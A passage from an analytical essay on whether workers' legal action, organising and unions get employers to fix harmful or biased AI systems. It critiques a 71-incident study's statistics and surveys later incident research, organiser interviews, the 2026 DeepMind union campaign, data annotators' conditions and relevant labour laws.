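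The Houston case also shows that legal action is hard to separate from organising. The lead plaintiff was a union of more than 6,100 members, yet the study counts the case as a legal response. It also counts the Deliveroo riders' case as a legal response, although an Italian union supported them. At least two of the nine legal incidents therefore involved organised workers using the courts, and the results for "collective action" exclude them.

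### Problems with the numbers

The study's summary statistics give the share of incidents that employers fixed as 26 per cent, or about 18 of 71. This is almost certainly a mistake. The text gives rates of 54 per cent for algorithmic-labour harms, 47 per cent for management harms and 43 per cent for recommendation harms. The overall rate can't be 26 per cent if nearly every incident belongs to a group with a rate of 43 per cent or more.

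Employers probably fixed 33 of the 71 incidents, or 46 per cent. The six fixed incidents in the strongest management combination have a coverage of 18.2 per cent, and 6 divided by 0.182 is 33. Every other coverage figure in the study gives the same total. The detailed results alone contain 30 different incidents that ended in a fix, far more than 18.

The correction makes the results less impressive. Nearly every combination in the study appears to lead to success when compared with an average fix rate of 26 per cent, but two fixes out of three or two out of four are unremarkable when the average is 46 per cent.

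The study also contains smaller errors. The text puts the success rate of legal action by workers without expertise at 86 per cent, but the results table gives 78 per cent (seven of nine). The shares of incidents with and without a worker response add up to 104 per cent. The study also treats the Stanford doctors and Houston teachers as having high labour market power in one analysis, then uses both cases in another as evidence of what works for "less powerful workers". The doctors and teachers lack expertise only in the study's narrow sense.

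Collective action, the response that matters most to the dispute over organising, occurred in five of the 71 incidents (about 7 per cent). Only three of those five appear in a combination that the study reports. If employers had a 47 per cent chance of fixing each of those three whatever the workers did, they would fix at least two nearly half the time. The study therefore can't show whether collective action helps, or whether it works less well than going to court.

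Researchers who use QCA usually want a consistency of at least 75 or 80 per cent before they call a combination sufficient for an outcome. In the detailed results, only three of nine combinations reach 75 per cent, and two of those three are internal complaints. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that internal complaints are the least trustworthy part of their data. A company has good reason to publicise a complaint it resolved. When it ignores one, the workers often go to the press or a lawyer, and the incident enters the database as a media campaign or a lawsuit. Three of the six successes in the strongest management result were internal complaints. Without them, the success rate falls to three of four.

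Workers' responses also depend on what the employer does. If a company repairs a fault in a day, its staff have no reason to protest, and the incident counts as a fix without a response. If it refuses for months, they are more likely to act, so workers will tend to respond to the harms that are hardest to fix. This could make their responses look less effective than they are.

All 71 incidents came from news reports, mostly ones in which workers told their own stories. As Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out, professionals are more likely to know a journalist or to feel safe talking to one. The study had no usable information on the workers' race, sex, age or immigration status. It covers only AI that employers were already using, so it leaves out successes such as the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on AI before the technology had spread through the industry.

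### What carries over to algorithmic bias

Very few of these workers built the systems that harmed them. They were drivers, teachers, doctors and make-up artists whom software scored, scheduled or replaced. Engineers who find a bias in a product usually lack the personal stake these workers had, so they may not fight as hard or win as often.

Only some of the harms were discriminatory, and the study doesn't analyse those separately. One case close to the kind of bias at issue here involved an algorithm that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built to help assess PhD applications. It reproduced the department's existing demographic inequalities. The study counts this as fixed after an internal complaint by people with both expertise and labour market power. One would hope a diverse and confident technical staff might work this way, but this is only one case,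 and the study contains no measure of the algorithm's bias before or after.

The results on algorithmic labour are probably the most relevant, and they are discouraging for organising. This group includes software that harms the public by doing a professional's job badly, such as a predictive policing system in Oakland with biased output. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan observe that the people the police targeted were more likely to publicise the problem than the officers who used the software. Workers' responses made no visible difference to harms in this group. If that pattern is real, employees are best at getting AI fixed when it harms them, and outsiders harmed by it have to seek help from someone else.

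The finding about labour market power may transfer better. AI engineers are expensive and hard to replace, so they resemble the workers whose responses led to fixes in six of seven management incidents. But Gebru and Mitchell had the same advantages at Google and lost their jobs.

### Newer incident data

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison, though several have used more recent or larger collections of incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents of all kinds, with about 87 per cent accuracy. The company or person responsible made a public statement in 51 per cent of them. Changes to the system's design followed in 11 per cent, content removal or product recalls in 11 per cent, compensation in 6 per cent and permanent withdrawal in 4 per cent. At most a third of the incidents therefore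 led to anything like a fix, and fewer if some had more than one of these remedies.

That is lower than the 46 per cent for harmed workers. Workers may do better than the public because they have some leverage over their employer. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan may also have found more fixes because they searched for follow-up reports. Xiao and colleagues didn't separate workers from other people. In their data, people harmed by a system mostly appear as complainants or plaintiffs, while companies made nearly all the design changes. Only a company can change its own software, though, so this doesn't show that the complaints had no effect.

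Some evidence supports the idea that the victim's power matters. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents from the same database as the 71-incident study. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages at users, but opened an investigation within a month when it harmed another organisation. Where users were the victims, substantial responses came mainly when a law applied. This pattern fits the finding that workers with little power of their own do best by going to court, but it is based on a handful of incidents. Only five of the 163 reports labelled as responses in the database were official statements volunteered by the developer or deployer.

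De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, found 286 workplace incidents in the same database up to November 2025 and matched 214 of them to particular job tasks. They asked people who knew those tasks what they wanted from an AI system, such as precision or clear explanations. In 84 per cent of the 214 incidents, system behaviour that workers didn't want contributed to the harm. If this is right, employers could prevent many harms by consulting staff before they buy or build a system, without waiting for a protest. But a language model judged the cause of each incident from news reports, and the study didn't follow what happened afterwards.

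Larger collections of incidents still miss repairs that were never made public. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three databases. They point out that lawsuits and regulators' orders become public much more often than retraining or other engineering work. Studies that rely on public records will therefore tend to overstate the share of fixes that come from legal pressure.

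Workplaces with little collective action can still harm workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse staff whose work an algorithm directs and tracks, found little evidence of collective action. Workers got round the system individually, for example by leaving one last item unprocessed to stretch a break. The researchers suggest that the company's close monitoring of union activity may explain why they didn't organise.

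For workers like these, the law and organising may work best together. Washington and Colorado have introduced rules on how ride-hailing platforms can shut drivers out of their accounts. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps labour organisers use such rules by estimating a driver's lost wages. That could win drivers compensation, which would count as a fix even if the algorithm that shut them out stayed the same.

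## What workers report and how much leverage they have

An employee who finds bias in a product usually needs someone else's agreement to fix it. Interviews with responsible-AI staff and engineers help explain why employees often don't get that agreement. Interviews with union organisers show what employees want when they act together.

### Why people who notice bias often can't act

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their organisation acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Some had taken on the work in addition to their official jobs, so it did little for their careers.

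In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products, and identified three obstacles. Teams work towards launch dates, and a fairness check can delay a launch. Companies reward staff for improving metrics, and ethics is hard to measure. Companies also reorganise their teams often, which breaks up the relationships these workers rely on to persuade colleagues.

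Suppose a tester finds, two weeks before a launch, that a program misreads a fifth of darker-skinned women. If the product manager delays the launch, they will miss a target and get no visible credit for preventing an embarrassment. If the company then moves the manager to another team, the tester has to start again with a new one.

Ali and colleagues also found that people who raise ethical problems take a personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. This is a serious problem for the argument that diverse hiring reduces bias, which depends on those same people speaking up. Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell show how large the risk can be.

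Ordinary engineers describe similar limits. In *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because their company had incentives not to or they couldn't afford to lose the job. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems isn't enough, and that engineers also need collective power to resolve them. The interviews support the first claim well. The second is a reasonable proposal that the study didn't test.

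*The Future of Tech Labor*, the interview study by Sum and colleagues, cites research by Widder which found that engineers who build one component of a larger system feel cut off from its eventual effects. For example, someone who writes a general face-matching component may never learn that a customer has used it to lock drivers out of their accounts.

These studies can't show how often a report of bias doesn't lead to a fix, because engineers whose managers fixed the problem have less reason to volunteer for an interview. The researchers also relied on employees' accounts and didn't measure bias in any system. But the obstacles they found would affect employees of any background. If a company hires more people who notice bias but keeps the same launch dates and targets, it should expect more reports of bias but not necessarily more fixes.

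### What organisers want and what they have won

Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 workplaces in the United States for about 90 minutes each. The organisers included engineers, product managers, customer support staff, union employees and a few gig and warehouse workers. The researchers recruited them through social media, an online group run by the Tech Workers Coalition (a grassroots network that trains organisers) and flyers at an organising conference.

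Many interviewees had started organising after their company dismissed someone. One company fired a popular colleague who had spoken against management's decisions, and the union's central demand became a fairer disciplinary process. Pay was another common reason. A contractor at a large technology company reported earning a third as much as the person at the opposite desk for the same work on the same project. Interviewees across the sample also described harassment and racial discrimination that management hadn't dealt with, although their companies claimed to support diversity.

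One organiser said employee resource groups made people feel supported but "didn't increase their negotiating power". Such a group can still start a protest, as Google's LGBT network did.

Many interviewees wanted a say in what their companies made. Sum and colleagues report that the interviewees' main ethical concerns were climate change, policing and the military. Algorithmic bias isn't among them, though some objections to police technology may have been about it. Workers in more precarious jobs mostly put pay and job security first.

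Workers trying to organise faced legal and technical obstacles. At one company, US labour law excluded colleagues abroad from the union vote. Management then told those colleagues that the union was against international workers, and the campaign lost. Another company shut down its internal chat system for several weeks after it discovered the organising, so nobody could tell who had survived a round of layoffs. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the US to a particular employer, risked deportation if they lost their jobs.

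Owners could also defeat a union without winning a vote. At one start-up, investors withdrew their money after the campaign became public, and management told staff that voting for a union would probably put the company out of business. Another company offered every employee money to leave, most accepted, and the union dissolved. Several other unions ended when another company bought the business and treated its workers as new hires.

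Organisers won higher pay, better health insurance, more job security and stronger protection against discrimination and intrusive monitoring. Many valued the friendships, skills and political understanding they gained at least as much. The concrete gains that Sum and colleagues list all concern working conditions. Some of these could indirectly help reduce algorithmic bias, since an engineer whom the company can't easily dismiss takes less risk in reporting it. None of the interviewees describes such a report leading to a changed system.

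The study is more useful for explaining organising than for judging it, because everyone in the sample had chosen to organise. It leaves out employees who opposed a union or thought it irrelevant. Three of the four researchers disclose that they had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The team also withheld some results that employers could use against unions. This is a defensible way to protect the people they interviewed, but it means readers can't see all the evidence on why campaigns fail. The researchers didn't record race or gender systematically, so the study can't show whether organisers from under-represented groups raised the issue of bias more often than others.

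### What employees were demanding in 2026

The campaign at Google DeepMind in London is a good test of what AI researchers ask for when they have unusual bargaining strength. On 5 May 2026, employees asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. According to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), the CWU said the employees wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI. Some reports described this as a vote to unionise, but Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's general employees hadn't held a vote.

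Two weeks later Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks didn't produce an agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says about 1,000 staff are eligible. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as box-ticking. Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

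*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes the organisers' plans just before the expected ballot. The article appeared in a newsletter from The Worker Agency, an advocacy firm, and relies on union supporters as sources. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, particularly those that would let armies automate killing or governments spy on people indiscriminately. An engineer could perhaps use such a right to refuse to release a biased product, but the organisers didn't give that as its purpose.

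A change to DeepMind's employment contracts could matter more for bias. In early November, Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish news report, described staff objections to terms that could silence them even after they left. Steinhorn reports that the contracts barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. After Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military work, published the terms, the company was looking to amend them retroactively, according to Steinhorn. If it amends them, former employees will be freer to describe faults in its models, including bias. Liguori had taken part in the union effort, but her resignation and the publicity seem to have contributed more to this concession than any bargaining did.

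In the United States, the largest recent demand at Google was for protection from layoffs. In July 2026, more than 100 employees rallied at its headquarters and union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Meta had recently sent layoff notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The Google petition had somewhat more signatures than the 2018 petition against Project Maven, which about 4,000 people signed.

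Employees also organised over war and immigration enforcement. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* follows Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google who joined the Tech Workers Coalition because of the company's work for Israel during the war in Gaza. It names AI and the immigration agency ICE as new reasons to unionise. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026), an interview for the left-wing advocacy outlet Truthout, attributes unrest to the US military, the police, ICE and the Israeli occupation.

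Algorithmic bias isn't a leading demand in any of these accounts. Reporters tend to name only a campaign's largest issues, so bias may well come up in meetings without being reported. But if employees can apply only limited pressure, in late 2026 they are mostly applying it to jobs, military work and deportations.

Retaliation may discourage demands about products more than demands about pay. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. US law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but its protection is much less clear for those who protest a product's effect on people outside the company.

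Most of Google's US employees have no union that can bargain for them. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, is a minority union. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, Blanc (2026) asks whether such unions sometimes become cliques of left-wing activists, though Blanc is sympathetic to them and was passing on a criticism. Members who joined mostly for political reasons may care more about bias than the average engineer does, and their union may find it harder to claim that it speaks for that engineer.

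### Whether AI has weakened engineers' leverage

Tech workers have lost power recently, "especially because of AI", according to the socialist magazine Jacobin's introduction to an October 2026 interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine. Both took part in the tech workers' movement and had just published a history of it, *Against Tech Oligarchy*. Kickstarter dismissed Redwine for helping to organise its union, according to Collective Action in Tech's *Against Tech Oligarchy*.

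In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan traces the change to 2022 and gives two other causes. Rising interest rates made companies less willing to spend money on keeping staff happy, and executives had grown tired of protests and wanted to regain control. Before 2022, an engineer who disliked an employer could quickly find another, and companies tried to live up to their employees' values partly to keep them.

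The timing supports Tan's explanation over the one in the magazine's introduction. In 2022 AI could not yet do much of a software engineer's job, so it can't have started the decline, though AI may well be prolonging it. One customer support worker told Sum and colleagues that management used AI to justify job cuts. Several interviewees, including engineers, were out of work, some for well over a year.

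Tan also says that companies singled out diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators for layoffs to shift the balance of power towards management. That motive is hard to prove, because these teams bring in little revenue and a company that only wanted to save money might have cut them too. Either way, the layoffs removed people whose job was to find bias, along with people who ran diversity programmes.

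Engineers can strike as well as threaten to leave, but strikes in technology seem to have been weak even before AI could replace much of the work. When engineers at The New York Times walked out around the 2024 presidential election, turnout was high but nothing important broke. Tan tells Blanc that many technology workers build future products, so stopping work doesn't reduce current income. In Engelberg Center's *Book Event*, Redwine describes a union drive at Twitter in 2022. After Elon Musk bought the company, he laid off about 80 per cent of the staff and froze the code when he heard that workers were planning a strike, but Twitter kept running.

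AI could weaken engineers' individual threats to quit but make a collective walkout easier to organise. Suppose ten engineers maintain a product and new tools let five do the same work. The company dismisses the other five, who are then available to replace anyone who quits, so each remaining engineer has less leverage alone. But if the remaining five walk out together, they stop as much work as a walkout by all ten would have before, and only five people have to agree. This advantage disappears if the tools can keep the product running without them.

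People who see new opportunities for worker leverage mostly point to the engineers who build AI. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026), an opinion article, argues that these engineers have more power than they realise because they are expensive to hire and train and hard to replace. Steinhorn's interviewees see similar leverage at DeepMind, where they say management worries about people leaving and hasn't laid anyone off for years. They also want to unionise before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable, which suggests that they expect their leverage to shrink.

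Jacobin's *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley’s Overlords* (2025) claims that tech workers can still bring the industry to a halt. The strike at The New York Times and the layoffs at Twitter make that hard to believe of tech workers in general. It is more plausible that a few hundred researchers at a leading AI company could do so, though nobody has tried.

AI has probably made leverage more unequal among workers. It has weakened the position of support staff and many ordinary programmers, while top AI researchers still have strong leverage for now. This judgement is based on interviews and a few cases, because no study has measured the effect. AI has also given people a reason to organise. Redwine tells Jacobin that organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that the new campaigns are mostly about AI.

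The employees with the most leverage may be poorly placed to reduce algorithmic bias. Researchers at a leading laboratory can influence a general-purpose model, but many biased decisions come from hiring, credit or health-care software built by much less well-known companies. Engineers at those companies are probably easier to replace and less likely to attract press attention. Few of them belong to a union. Steinhorn cites US government figures of 3.7 per cent union membership in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere.

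### People who label data and rate answers

Annotators and raters handle the material models learn from, so they are well placed to notice some biases. Someone who labels hate speech may see that the instructions treat a harmless word from her dialect as an insult. But the client usually writes the instructions and decides what to do when annotators disagree, and the annotator often works for a contractor in another country.

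Working conditions can be very poor. *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, published in the labour-aligned magazine *In These Times*, quotes a visitor to an annotation company in Kenya and Uganda who compared it to a sweatshop. A worker who can barely afford to lose a day's pay is unlikely to spend time challenging a labelling guide.

Annotators can also lose their jobs once their labels have trained a system well enough. A data analyst told Sum and colleagues that labelling data for AI had replaced the more interesting parts of the job. Hundreds of collaborators in India then lost their work because the company thought the system had learned enough from them. A company can keep using labels after dismissing the annotators who made them, while engineers who maintain a product remain useful after its launch.

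Another data worker suspected that labels from an earlier job had helped to train weapons, and wanted the right to withdraw those labels. This right would give annotators power over models, because they could threaten to withdraw training data as well as labour. It would be hard to apply, since removing examples from a dataset doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

Data workers have organised despite these disadvantages. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. In the United States, people who rate Google's search results for a contractor won a pay rise to at least $14 an hour from January 2023 after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union. In 2025 GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during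 a dispute over pay and conditions.

The documented gain in these cases is higher pay. No published account seems to show that annotators' organising changed a labelling guide or made a model less biased. Better pay for annotators might still improve labels if it gave them time to think about difficult examples.

The chain of companies makes demands about labels especially hard to win. *The Tech Workes Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* explains that US law requires an employer to bargain only with its own employees. A union at a contractor can negotiate wages with the contractor, but the AI company that wrote the labelling guide usually has no duty to bargain with the union.

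### What the law lets workers bargain over

Even a strong union may have no legal right to raise bias in a product. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gets the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google has taken this view of the right's scope in its dispute with DeepMind staff, according to Steinhorn. If the employees win their ballot, they could still have to persuade Google to discuss military contracts or tests for bias.

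However, unions in Britain gained a legal right of access to workplaces at the end of October 2026, and Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). More members would give a union more influence over subjects that the law leaves to negotiation.

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, have stronger rights over technology. They are common in Germany and several other European countries. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

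The table compares what four laws cover.

| Law | What it gives workers a say in | Does it cover bias in products sold to others? |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | Pay, hours and working conditions, where a majority union exists | Rarely |
| UK statutory recognition | Pay, hours and holidays | Only if the employer agrees |
| German Works Constitution Act | Software that can monitor staff; criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals | No |
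| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated decisions about people who work through platforms | No |

Germany's hiring rules are the most relevant to the kind of bias Amazon found in its recruiting tool. A German works council has the right to approve an employer's criteria for selecting staff, even if the employer uses AI to draw them up. The council could withhold approval until the employer had tested whether the criteria put women at a disadvantage. But if the employer bought the tool, the vendor would be accountable to the employer, and the vendor's own works council would have no say over how the tool treated the employer's applicants.

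Courts can also read these rights narrowly. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council couldn't block a company's rules on using ChatGPT, because employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did with them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive ties workers' representatives more closely to the repair of a system than the other three laws do. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms that find a high risk of discrimination must take steps, which can include changing the system or ending its use. A delivery company with a scoring system like Deliveroo's would have to look for the fault itself, without waiting for riders to sue. The law is too new for anyone to have measured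 whether it reduces bias.

Unions can sometimes negotiate more than the law guarantees. An organiser told Sum and colleagues about meeting members of a nurses' union whose contract included transparency about algorithms. Nurses use software of this kind on patients, so such a clause could help them notice when it underestimates how ill some patients are. They would still have to get the hospital or its supplier to correct the software.
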